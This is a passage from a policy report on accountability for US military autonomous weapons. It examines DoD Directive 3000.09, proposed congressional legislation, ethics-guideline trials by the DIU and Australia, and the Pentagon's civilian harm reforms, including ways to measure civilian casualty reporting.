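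In Bovens's terms, the Army is an actor reporting to a forum that has power over it, because the officials can refuse approval. But they judge the weapon before anyone has used it. Although the directive requires monitoring and data collection after fielding, it does not require the Army to report an incident to the officials who approved the munition, or to hold an inquiry. Other policies deal with suspected war crimes. If the munition attacked a farm truck because of a software error, the same three officials could approve its successor without knowing about the attack.

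### What the public knows about the reviews

The Pentagon has not published how many weapons officials have approved or rejected, or how many waivers they have granted. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive does not require officials to publish their decisions, and announcing that a weapon had passed review could reveal a secret programme or show an enemy how the weapon finds its targets. Even a published count of reviews would be hard to interpret, because exempt weapons never reach the senior officials and one approval can cover later variants of the same weapon. A count of zero could mean that the Pentagon had no autonomous weapons outside the exemptions, or that it had waived every review.

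Congress has tried to get the information for itself through its annual defence acts. The 2024 act requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and explain why. Section 1066 of the 2025 act added the annual report on approvals and deployments. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days of issuing it, describe the weapon, give the rationale and say how long the waiver should last. It also requires the annual report to cover legal reviews.

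These committees could be an effective forum because they can question officials in closed hearings and cut a programme's funding. But they may receive a notice a month after the waiver, when troops have already used the weapon, and the secretary can move details into a classified annex. The notices also cover only permission to use weapons, not how troops use them, so the committees could have a complete list of approved weapons without learning about any incidents.

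Counting waivers could also mislead an evaluator. Section 1061 applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, but if the replacement no longer required senior review, officials would have nothing to waive. The waiver notices would stop, and the department would seem stricter even though it had dropped the review requirement.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon may soon replace the directive. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI, which gave the department 90 days to rewrite the directive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered AI suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider its own restraints. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against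 the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

The 90 days ran out in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. Because of the duty to notify Congress, members of the defence committees may learn of a replacement before anyone else.

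### The Coons-Reed bill

Three days after Trump signed the memorandum, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The bill would put a version of the review into federal law, so a defence secretary could not rewrite it. It would also make it department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, under continuous and rigorous human oversight.

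The bill would copy many of the directive's checks almost word for word but change who carries them out. The under secretary for research and engineering would alone verify a weapon before prototyping or formal development and, after consulting the vice chairman, again before fielding. A single decision-maker is easier to hold to account because they can't shift the blame to colleagues. But this under secretary also directs weapons research, and the under secretary for policy, who has less at stake in a new weapon, would lose the power to reject it.

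Under the bill, each verification would be valid for three years. The directive has no such limit, so an approval can last as long as the weapon does not change substantially. After three years, the service would have to justify the weapon again, and by then the reviewer might have a record of use to ask about. Weapons that had passed the old review or been exempt from it would also have to go through the new one, unless one of the bill's exceptions applied.

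The risk tiers would probably achieve less. A weapon would be at Level 1 if its failure posed little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk was moderate to high. Almost any weapon that can kill would belong in Level 2. The bill also attaches no separate duties to the two levels for weapons. Although it calls them levels of human judgement, it does not specify what more an operator must do at Level 2.

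The bill is much stricter on operator intervention, though it allows an exception. Personnel would have to monitor deployed AI-enabled weapons consistently and be able to disengage or deactivate any that behaved in an unintended or illegal way. A drone without a radio link, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, could not meet these conditions. A later clause would allow weapons that no operator continuously monitors if the defence secretary reviewed the weapon, found it safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives, and notified the defence committees. Any of the committees could block the exception by objecting within 30 days.

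The committees' power to object is a stronger check than anything in section 1061, because it applies before the weapon is used. But if they do not object within 30 days, the weapon would be exempt from the monitoring duty and most of the bill's other requirements, apparently including renewal every three years. The weapons hardest to supervise would then receive the least oversight once in service. A ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgement would still apply to them.

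The under secretary could also waive an updated legal review for more than a year, with no maximum set by the bill, if the military was deploying a weapon in a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. Under these conditions, an army is most likely to want a new weapon quickly and mistakes do the most harm.

### The Senate committee's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act on 10 June. Liang explains that the text largely follows the Coons-Reed bill but also includes substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The draft would ban the military from using lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgement, but would leave most autonomous weapons lawful. Bloomberg Law's headline, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), overstated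 the proposed ban.

The committee tried to explain what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, receive adequate data from it, and intervene or end its attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allowed manual control. The department would have to keep records of the data and logic the weapon used to select its targets.

Records of target selection would cover the last seconds of an attack, which a launch record cannot. But a loitering munition explodes when it attacks, so it would have to transmit these records during the flight, which requires a radio link and may reveal its position. Otherwise the army would have only the software version, the target types the weapon was set to attack and the test results. Those would help investigators reconstruct an error but could not show how the weapon had classified the object it attacked.

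The duty to allow intervention raises a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that the main military attraction of these weapons is that they could work where communications are poor or jammed. Requiring a working link at all times would forbid that use, but if Congress required only that the weapon have a link when it leaves the factory, an operator might be unable to stop it in the field. An evaluator would therefore need to know how often operators could actually have intervened, which a certificate that the equipment was installed would not show.

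The committee assigned the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to check that weapons work as expected. Liang points out that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With more duties and a third of the money, the office could end up doing reviews that are mostly a formality.

Two other bills dealt more directly with who is answerable. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) would require the department to identify an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI had contributed to choosing the target. That would prevent later disputes about who was in charge but would not settle whether the commander was at fault. The phrase "class of engagements" is also loose enough that one general might answer for a whole campaign. In the House, the *Human Authority Over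 Autonomous Weapons Act* would require the department to identify everyone responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. For the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target using information that did not come exclusively from AI.

### The proposed incident repository

For anyone planning a pilot, the most useful proposal in the committee's draft is an incident repository with data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) quotes the committee as calling it "centralized", which matters because a unit that keeps its own reports can easily forget them. The Pentagon does not currently publish a count of such incidents for autonomous weapons.

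The House committee proposed a related programme to identify, track, analyse and fix problems with AI systems across the department, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that both contractors and department staff could report incidents. These would include events in which an AI system caused unintended harm or could foreseeably have caused it, operated outside its approved limits, or performed materially worse than it should. The definition would cover near misses, but it would also place a chatbot that revealed confidential files alongside a drone that attacked the wrong vehicle, and it might exclude the Harpy, which is autonomous without modern AI.

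Either scheme would give evaluators incidents to count, but a rise could again reflect better reporting rather than more failures, a problem American regulators already face with crashes of automated cars. A total also means little without the number of engagements. A brigade with three incidents in 100 engagements has a rate of 3%, ten times the 0.3% rate of a brigade with six in 2,000, yet it would look better in a table that listed only incidents. The committee's target selection records could supply the number of engagements if the department kept them for every attack, not only for those that went wrong.

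Someone also has to act on the reports in a repository. If an analyst reads a report and changes the software, the next flight may be safer, but nobody has been held to account. Accountability would require an official who could question the commander and impose consequences, and soldiers who expected this might report less. Aviation authorities often separate safety reporting from discipline for this reason. A military that used one database for both purposes could end up with neither good safety data nor many findings of fault.

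### The compromise on the 2027 defence act

Liang says the House version of the defence act instructed the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate draft, but was less specific and left more to the department's judgment. The House committee also wanted guidelines for software that recommends targets or influences decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

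On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, but the motion failed because it needed 60 votes. The House passed its bill on 22 July. Negotiators then worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on 8 December.

The committee's draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), covered autonomous weapons and AI in section 1647 and human oversight of the use of force in section 1653. The negotiators could keep both sections, but the House's preference for deference gave them a reason to weaken or drop them. The committee's wording therefore indicates what some senators wanted, and may differ from what the Pentagon will have to do.

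Congress is used to ordering pilot programmes. The research and testing title of the compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists five, including pilots on devices that reduce muzzle blast, the security of AI data and prizes for meeting acquisition needs. None of the five concerns accountability for autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's draft had also proposed a pilot on subsidies for combat boots. Congress could order a similar trial of incident reports for autonomous weapons.

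### The directive and the bill as regulatory pilots

The directive and the Coons-Reed bill both fail most of the tests for an experiment, though neither was meant to be one. The comparison shows how much a government would have to add to make either one an experiment.

| Feature of a pilot | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None |
| Comparison group | None, because it covers the whole department | None, for the same reason |
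| Outcome measure | None; its checks concern the weapon and its users' training | None; its checks are similar |
| Expiry date | None | None for the rule, although each verification would lapse after three years |
| Published evaluation | None | None, although Congress would receive an annual report until January 2037 |

The missing baseline would be the easiest problem to fix. The Senate committee's repository could supply one, but only if it opened before the other duties took effect. If units began reporting incidents in the same month that they began keeping target selection records, evaluators could not tell how many incidents occurred under the old rules. A year of incident reports before the other duties began would have given them a baseline.

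A comparison group is harder to find. Weapons that the Pentagon exempts from senior review would make a poor one, because an exempt ship's gun that shoots down missiles under supervision differs from a munition that hunts for rocket launchers in almost every way that affects the risk. If the exempt weapons had fewer incidents, an evaluator could conclude only that defending a ship is safer than searching a battlefield, not whether the review reduces incidents. The bill's Levels 1 and 2 would mislead in the same way, because officials would assign weapons to them according to risk.

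The annual report to Congress would cover the administration of the new law, which probably means it would count reviews and verifications. Those counts measure process, and the department could complete every review on time while its weapons kept hitting the wrong targets at the same rate. An evaluation would have to link each review to what the weapon later did, and the Coons-Reed bill does not require anyone to record that.

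The House bill's duty to verify targets would end after five years. This time limit resembles a pilot's, but it would be only a sunset clause because the duty would apply to every American unit at once.

Other changes would make even a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance issued two months after Hegseth proposed a new command for autonomous warfare. If the command, a rewritten directive and the 2027 act all arrived within a year of one another, incidents might rise because troops had many more weapons, or fall because the new command had trained them better. An evaluator with only department-wide figures could not separate either effect from the law's.

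## Trials of ethics guidelines on American and Australian defence projects

Directive 3000.09 covers the whole Pentagon, but defence officials in the United States and Australia have also tested ethics guidelines on a few AI projects at a time. These trials are the closest military precedents for piloting an accountability rule. They show fairly well how much work such a rule involves and where people get stuck. They offer much less evidence about whether it makes anyone more accountable, because the known American projects were mostly medical, maintenance and analysis software, and the Australian system did not yet exist.

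### The American worksheets

The Defense Innovation Unit is a Pentagon office that pays commercial technology companies to develop prototypes for the military. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Jared Dunnmon, the unit's technical director for AI at the time, told Federal News Network that companies then wanted to know what the principles required them to do. In November 2021 the unit published its Responsible AI Guidelines, a set of three worksheets that companies and officials complete as a project progresses. Dunnmon and VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) describe questions along these lines:

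- Planning: What is the task, and how well does the current way of doing it work? Where do the data come from, and are they relevant? Who will use the system, and whom could it harm?
- Development: How will the developers deal with flawed data? How will someone audit the system?
- Deployment: Does the system still work well on new data? Have conditions changed since the developers built it? Is anyone still checking for harm?

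For software that predicts engine failures, a team might record how many failures mechanics catch without it, then check after deployment whether the software still does better than the mechanics on a new type of engine.

The Defense Innovation Unit tried the questions on real contracts. Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021) lists projects on predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chains. The guidelines report also included case studies of a health care project with Google among the suppliers and a project with the data company Quantifind to help analysts counter foreign influence operations. According to the unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, 11 companies piloted the worksheets that year. The unit's training workshop used a pizza delivery drone as its worked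 example.

The guidelines were not Pentagon policy, but a contract could require a company to follow them. The company usually showed that it had done so by submitting a completed worksheet for the unit to accept. This is a modest form of accountability in Bovens's sense, since officials could question the answers and reject them. But they were judging how well the company had documented its problems. According to the unit's review, a successful process reveals problems but does not necessarily solve them.

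### Results of the American trial

Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* reports two technical lessons from the company's project. Developers need to weigh the better performance of larger language models against the biases they can introduce, and they need to test the whole system as well as each model in it. Quantifind also says the guidelines mirrored many of its existing practices. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the worksheets may have changed little about how it worked.

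Dunnmon described a more substantial effect. After seeing how much upkeep an AI system needs, some people doubted that theirs was worth having, and the unit told them they might be right. A rule that leads an army to abandon a bad weapon before building it could prevent more harm than any later investigation. Dunnmon did not say how many projects this affected or whether anyone cancelled one.

The 2022 review is mostly about practical difficulties. Some companies gave answers too short for officials to judge. One feared revealing its algorithm and was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias until the unit promised confidentiality and asked for a description of its metrics instead of its code. Others consulted their lawyers because they could not tell whether the guidelines were law.

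The Defense Innovation Unit estimated that each of the three worksheets took two to six hours, or six to 18 hours in total, and longer for riskier projects. That is a small burden for a company developing a weapon. The unit had more work to do itself, since every project had a programme manager, a technical expert and support from a dedicated team with technical and ethical expertise, staff that few combat brigades could spare.

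The most worrying finding for autonomous weapons is that, after deployment, the Pentagon often lacked the staff or tools to monitor a system and relied on the supplier to monitor itself. If an army ran an incident reporting rule this way, a drone's manufacturer would decide whether the drone had malfunctioned. Military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring, and the unit knew of no case in which defence staff had audited a deployed AI system.

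The review also found that companies with a solid grasp of the guidelines' requirements tended to perform better overall, and recommended considering this when choosing suppliers. That may be good advice, but the finding does not show that the worksheets improved anything, since a well-run company would probably produce both better software and better paperwork.

Eleven companies are too few for random assignment to separate the two explanations. Suppose the unit had given the worksheets to five of them at random, and four of those five had found a serious flaw before deployment, compared with two of the other six. Even if the worksheets made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 18% of the time.

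### The Australian method

Australia's guidelines came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra. The 104 participants came from 45 organisations, including the armed forces, arms companies, universities and the International Committee of the Red Cross. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan et al., 2020) groups their ideas into 20 topics under five headings: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The workshop organisers also developed three tools for project teams.

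The checklist has six steps. A team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, how it will work with human operators and resist misuse, and which ethical framework applies. The team then brings in experts and tests the system.

The risk matrix is a table in which a team records what it will do about each ethical problem and who will do it. The published example is about bias in an algorithm. The right-hand column below is an invented entry for a loitering munition that hunts rocket launchers.

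| Field | Published example | Invented entry for a munition |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | AI project activity | Training the target recognition software |
| Ethical issue | Unjust bias in the algorithm | The software may mistake farm trucks for launchers |
| Risk if ignored | High | High |
| Action | Evaluate the bias and reduce it | Test on images of local farm vehicles and retrain |
| Timeline | First and second quarters | Before the first live trial |
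| Outcome | Less risk to the project, for example through more support from stakeholders | Error rate below a limit set in advance |
| Person responsible | "Stakeholder #1" | The project's chief engineer, by name |
| Status | 50% complete | Not started |

Devitt and colleagues say the method should ensure that someone is assigned to each risk, but their example has a placeholder instead of a name, which a real team would presumably fill in. A more serious weakness is that the matrix defines risk as risk to the project's objectives. A team could rate the danger to a farmer as low because it would not delay the project. Even with a name filled in, the matrix makes that person responsible for dealing with a risk during development, not for a strike that kills the farmer two years later.

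The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is for projects whose ethical risk is above a certain threshold. In the plan, a contractor explains how it will ensure that its software meets the government's legal and ethical requirements. Officials can use the plan to follow the contractor's progress and to prepare the legal review required by Article 36. Of the three tools, the plan comes closest to an enforceable duty, because the organisers drafted it as a document that a contract could require.

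### The Australian case study

Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, were the first to formally apply the method. They examined an imagined command and control system that would let one operator manage many uncrewed vehicles. It was based on Allied IMPACT, a research system built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States and never intended for deployment. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 vehicles, a job that would normally need about 68 people. One of its modules led the operator through nine steps before a weapon was released.

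The case study was a desk exercise that took one person about eight weeks. Gaetjens and colleagues read documents, interviewed experts, watched a demonstration and worked through the 20 topics. They used an adapted version of the checklist but did not try the risk matrix or the assurance plan, the two tools that would have assigned responsibility to a person or a contractor. They also wrote seven scenarios in which the system might cause ethical problems, but did not test them on operators.

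The results are still useful for designing an accountability rule. The operator of such a system gives orders by choosing from a menu of "plays", such as searching an area. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether the operator should be held responsible for a bad outcome if they saw a better option that was not on the menu. A future version might also show less information to an operator whose voice or eye movements indicated stress. If the missing information later proved vital, it would be hard to blame the operator for not acting on it. An investigator would therefore need a record of the operator's orders and of the information and options the operator had at the time.

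Their main recommendation to the defence department was an accountability framework that settles when operators and commanders answer for decisions made by or with AI, and whether engineers should share responsibility. They noted that the method's accountability topic mostly covers record-keeping, and suggested adding the question of who is accountable for decisions and outcomes. They did not have time to examine existing defence policies thoroughly, so some of the gaps they reported may already have been filled.

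### What the trials measured

Neither the Defense Innovation Unit's review nor the Australian case study reports a comparison group, an outside evaluator or a lethal system in use. The unit assessed its own guidelines. In Australia, Kate Devitt was the lead author of the method and a co-author of the case study, and two of the six experts interviewed were among the case study's three authors. People who know a tool well are good at finding its practical faults, and both evaluations found many, but such people are less well placed to judge whether the tool was worth using.

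The American trial measured aspects of the process, such as how long a worksheet took and whether the answers were adequate. The Australian trial produced a list of ethical risks and suggestions for improving the method. Neither measured whether the guidelines led to fewer harmful errors, more findings of fault or better redress. The choice of projects would have made that difficult. A system that predicts engine failures can cause deaths if it is wrong, but it doesn't attack anything, so nobody has to account for its choice of target.

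### The frameworks after the trials

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) later built the American worksheets into a wider toolkit for AI projects. CDAO's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* links that toolkit to the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, so questions first tried on medical and supply chain software could now help a weapon gain approval. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes a question on whether a project has identified the senior people accountable for its ethical, legal and safety risks. CDAO's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*, also part of the toolkit, has teams record who sorts through incident reports. These questions are closer to an accountability rule than most of the original ones, although a team can answer them all without anyone investigating an incident.

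CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) also lists removing barriers to AI adoption among the toolkit's benefits. By January 2026 speed had become a much higher priority, and the defence secretary ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. That order does not show that officials stopped using the toolkit, but a project manager in a hurry can easily skip a questionnaire that no contract or order requires.

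The Australian method started with less authority. The 2020 report was not an official position of the defence department, and its three tools were still under internal review. The assurance plan was a draft, and officials and companies were to comment on it before the department considered putting it in contracts. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence releases report on ethical use of AI* (2021), which announced the method, presented the workshop's suggestions as a starting point. The case study then recommended a glossary, a guidebook for each tool and a quick way to identify the topics that matter most for a given system.

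Outsiders cannot easily tell how much such commitments influence purchases in 2026. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) looked at states that are changing their procurement to buy military AI faster. They found it difficult to establish how these states were carrying out their promises to use AI responsibly.

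### Writing the duties into contracts

Goussac and Boulanin argue that a state can turn such promises into obligations through procurement. A contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for certain risks and failures. They want ministries to set testable requirements before inviting bids, because adding them later is harder, and to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, required documents and test methods. A ministry also needs staff who can check a supplier's claims independently. The Defense Innovation Unit had similarly recommended, from experience, putting the ethics work in the initial statement of work so that companies could plan and price it.

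A contract for the loitering munition could require the manufacturer to hand over every test result, keep each version of the software and help investigators after an incident. Investigators could then learn what the manufacturer knew about the munition's tendency to attack trucks, which a launch record would not show.

Strict contracts could discourage companies from reporting problems, just as the threat of discipline could discourage soldiers. The Defense Innovation Unit wanted companies to disclose weaknesses without fear of legal or contractual consequences. A ministry that wanted to keep some consequences could penalise concealment more heavily than error. For example, if the munition misidentified a truck in a test, the manufacturer would have to report the error within a week and would pay a penalty only if it didn't. The ministry could still refuse to buy a munition that made too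 many mistakes.

The contract would bind the ministry and the manufacturer, but not the commander who used the munition. The farmer's family normally could not bring a claim under it. If the ministry wanted to keep a failure quiet, it could decline to enforce the reporting clause, and the manufacturer would have little reason to object.

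## The Pentagon's civilian harm reforms from 2022 to 2025

The American and Australian guidelines dealt with software before anyone used it in combat. In August 2022 the Pentagon began a much larger reform, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which also covered what happens after a strike by any weapon. The plan was due to finish in September 2025, but in February 2025 senior officials proposed scrapping or shrinking much of the programme. It began to lose staff and funding before anyone had measured whether it worked.

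### The failures behind the plan

The military already had a procedure for assessing reports that its strikes had killed civilians. The New York Times went to court for the records, and Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, examined 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. In those records:

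- Officials judged 216 of the reports credible, or about 16%.
- They recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases.
- They interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases.
- They made fewer than a dozen condolence payments.
- They recorded no finding of wrongdoing and no disciplinary action.

Some reports were presumably mistaken or concerned another country's aircraft, so a low share of credible reports does not by itself show that the military assessed them badly. But officials regularly dismissed reports because video showed no bodies in the rubble, even when the footage was too short to tell. In many cases, the command that had approved the strike also assessed it. A military spokesman told the newspaper that an honest mistake, made on the best available information, is not by itself a reason for discipline. That is reasonable, and many of the 216 cases may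 have been honest mistakes. But a command that assesses its own strikes and hardly ever interviews witnesses will have difficulty determining which mistakes were careless.

Congress had separately ordered an independent study, which the research organisation RAND carried out. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) found that the military's approach was inconsistent between regions and that the military applied a higher standard for calling a report credible than the one it stated. Officials often rejected reports without asking outside sources for enough information, even though outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017, according to an internal review in 2018. Michael McNerney, the lead author, told Army Times (2022) that the team called the department's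 data management a "hot mess", with spreadsheets scattered across shared drives.

The military made only 71 condolence payments in 2019, 65 in Afghanistan and six in Iraq, according to The Intercept (2020). Families in Syria received nothing, although the military acknowledged killing 21 civilians there in the first half of that year.

### What the plan changed

The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. The most important actions for accountability after a strike were new staff in the military's regional and functional commands, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise them, a common standard for assessing reports of civilian harm, a shared data system, and a review of the rules on responding to victims.

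A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 gave every command the same procedure for assessing reports of civilian harm. When a charity reports that an American strike killed a family in a village, for example, the command's assessment cell first checks whether any American operation could match the place and time. If so, a unit that had no direct part in the strike gathers the available evidence, including information from outside the military, and decides whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians, a threshold that predated the instruction.

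The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) lists six purposes for these assessments, including identifying causes, learning from mistakes and making it possible to respond to victims. Deciding who was at fault is not one of them, but a commander who suspects misconduct can order a separate investigation. In Bovens's terms, the new procedure mainly strengthened the reporting of conduct and left judgement and consequences to the chain of command.

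Under rules from 2020, commanders also decide whether to offer condolence payments after a strike kills or injures a civilian or damages property. The law does not require these payments, and the department regards them as expressions of sympathy, not as admissions of wrongdoing or compensation for the loss. Under Crootof's war torts, by contrast, a state would owe victims payment without proof of fault. The action plan called for a review of the department's guidance on such responses, but the 2020 rules still needed updating when the cuts began.

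### What was in place and what remains

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, although the appendix to its evaluation gives the split as six and five. The label "mostly complete" was generous, because an objective could qualify if just over half of its actions were mostly complete, and offices still working on an action, even behind schedule, counted towards the total. The objective that included the data system was rated "mostly complete" even though people who tested the system found it unusable.

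The acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed abolishing or sharply reducing the centre that February. Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but in the meantime the committee in charge of the plan stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for the data system, and commands moved their specialists to other jobs. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes what was left by July.

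| Part of the reform | February 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in commands | Most commands had assessment cells, but only a few had practised using them | Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had cut its team from ten people to one |
| Centre of excellence | About 40 staff | Nine staff |
| Common standard | In force, and five of ten commands had drafted matching rules of their own | In force, but under review |
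| Data system | Unfinished, with first use planned for October 2025 | Abandoned |
| Condolence payments | Commanders could offer them under the 2020 rules | The same rules, but no payments for the three Yemen strikes in which the Pentagon admits harming civilians in 2025 |

Federal law still requires the department to run the centre and to have a policy on civilian casualties. The under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, told the inspectors that the department complied because the centre still had full-time staff. Officials told The Intercept, however, that those staff could not investigate major incidents, such as the American attack in February 2026 that killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran. ProPublica's *Top commanders told Hegseth not to cut civilian protection program, poll showed* reports that the department is now considering a partial restoration.

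### Measuring accountability after a strike

Khan's figures suggest a practical way to measure accountability, which is to calculate the share of harm reports that pass each step of the process. In the Iraq and Syria records, officials confirmed about one report in six, made at most about one payment for every 20 confirmed cases and disciplined nobody. An evaluator who looked only at the first step would learn that the military had assessed more than a thousand reports, but not how few led to payments or discipline.

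The same method works for the American air campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen, which lasted from 15 March to 6 May 2025. By February 2026, almost nine months after it ended, Central Command had confirmed civilian harm in three strikes and was still assessing 15 other incidents. The three strikes killed 153 civilians and injured 243, according to the Department of War. Because the area was contested, the units involved had not visited the sites or interviewed witnesses and relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. The department decided in all three cases that a condolence payment was "not appropriate" and did not publish its reasons.

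The delay in acknowledging deaths and the quality of the record are also worth measuring. The Pentagon first publicly acknowledged these deaths in August 2026, about 16 months after the strikes, as Responsible Statecraft reported. For an attack on a migrant detention centre in Saada, the official table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, but the text below it gives 47 killed and 68 injured. The published totals match the table.

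An evaluator should count offers of payment as well as completed payments, because families can refuse them. According to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), the military worked with a charity to offer money to the families of two men killed in a December 2023 strike near al Hillah, Iraq. The families asked for no further contact. Counting only completed payments would make this case look the same as one in which the military had ignored the family.

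### Official and independent counts

These measures all start from reports that the military has received and, in some cases, accepted. An outside count gives an idea of what it has missed. Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, a database kept by a British group that tracks civilian casualties, puts the number of civilians killed by the coalition since 2014 at between 8,264 and 13,360. The coalition has confirmed 1,475 deaths. Dividing each end of the range by the official figure gives the ratio:

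- Low estimate: 8,264 ÷ 1,475 = 5.6
- High estimate: 13,360 ÷ 1,475 = 9.1

Airwars therefore counts between 5.6 and 9.1 deaths for each one the coalition has confirmed. Its range includes the confirmed deaths and those for which it considers the local reporting fair, but leaves out thousands more where the evidence is weak or contested.

The ratio does not show the true number of deaths. Airwars relies largely on local reports and cannot see the military's strike records, so it may sometimes blame the coalition for another force's bomb. The coalition has those records but seldom spoke to local people. An evaluator could still learn something from a change in the ratio, provided that Airwars kept counting in the same way.

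Even then, the ratio could mislead readers into concluding that official counting had become much more honest since the war in Iraq and Syria. For the 2025 Yemen campaign, Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths, according to Middle East Eye, or about 1.5 for each of the 153 that the Pentagon acknowledges. The Costs of War Project at Brown University counted 208, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and the Yemen Data Project counted at least 238.

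But two attacks, on the detention centre and on a port, account for 148 of the 153 acknowledged deaths, and attacks of that size are hard for any military to overlook. An official death count can come close to an independent one if it includes the few worst strikes, even if families who lost one or two people elsewhere hear nothing. Comparing incidents as well as deaths helps to reveal these omissions. In Iraq and Syria, the coalition has confirmed 368 incidents, about 24% of the 1,561 that Airwars includes in its range. In Yemen, Central Command had confirmed three cases and left 15 open.

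The American military told Airwars and The Independent that it had "no way of knowing" whether one deadly strike had relied on AI. Unless each strike record includes the weapon's operating mode, even a perfect count of civilian deaths would not show how many resulted from strikes on targets selected by a machine.

### Why acknowledged harm can rise

The number of civilian deaths a military acknowledges depends on how many civilians it kills and what share of those deaths it finds and admits. Suppose an army kills 100 civilians one year and acknowledges 15% of the deaths. It then introduces a reporting rule, and the next year it kills 60 civilians and acknowledges half of the deaths. The official count doubles from 15 to 30, although the army killed 40% fewer civilians. A newspaper with only the official figures would probably report that the rule had failed.

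Some increases in acknowledged civilian casualties come entirely from operations in earlier years. In its report on 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged for the first time that a 2018 joint ground and air operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, had killed eight civilians and injured 14. It also added a teenage boy to the known victims of a 2018 air strike near El Burr, Somalia. The El Burr case was reopened because civil society groups sent in new information, and investigators then re-examined the video and interviewed more people. These additions don't reflect how American forces behaved in 2025. An evaluator should therefore record each death under the date of the strike, and allow each period the same length of time for reports to arrive before comparing them.

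The Pentagon counted two civilian deaths in 2024 and 153 in 2025 (Singh and Ali 2026), and most of that increase was real. Independent counts also rose steeply, whereas they would have stayed roughly level if the Pentagon had only become better at reporting deaths. The Costs of War Project attributes five deaths to American operations in Yemen between December 2023 and January 2025, and 208 to the spring campaign. Better reporting is also an unlikely explanation because the Pentagon was already losing the staff who assess reports of civilian harm.

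### What an unfinished reform can show

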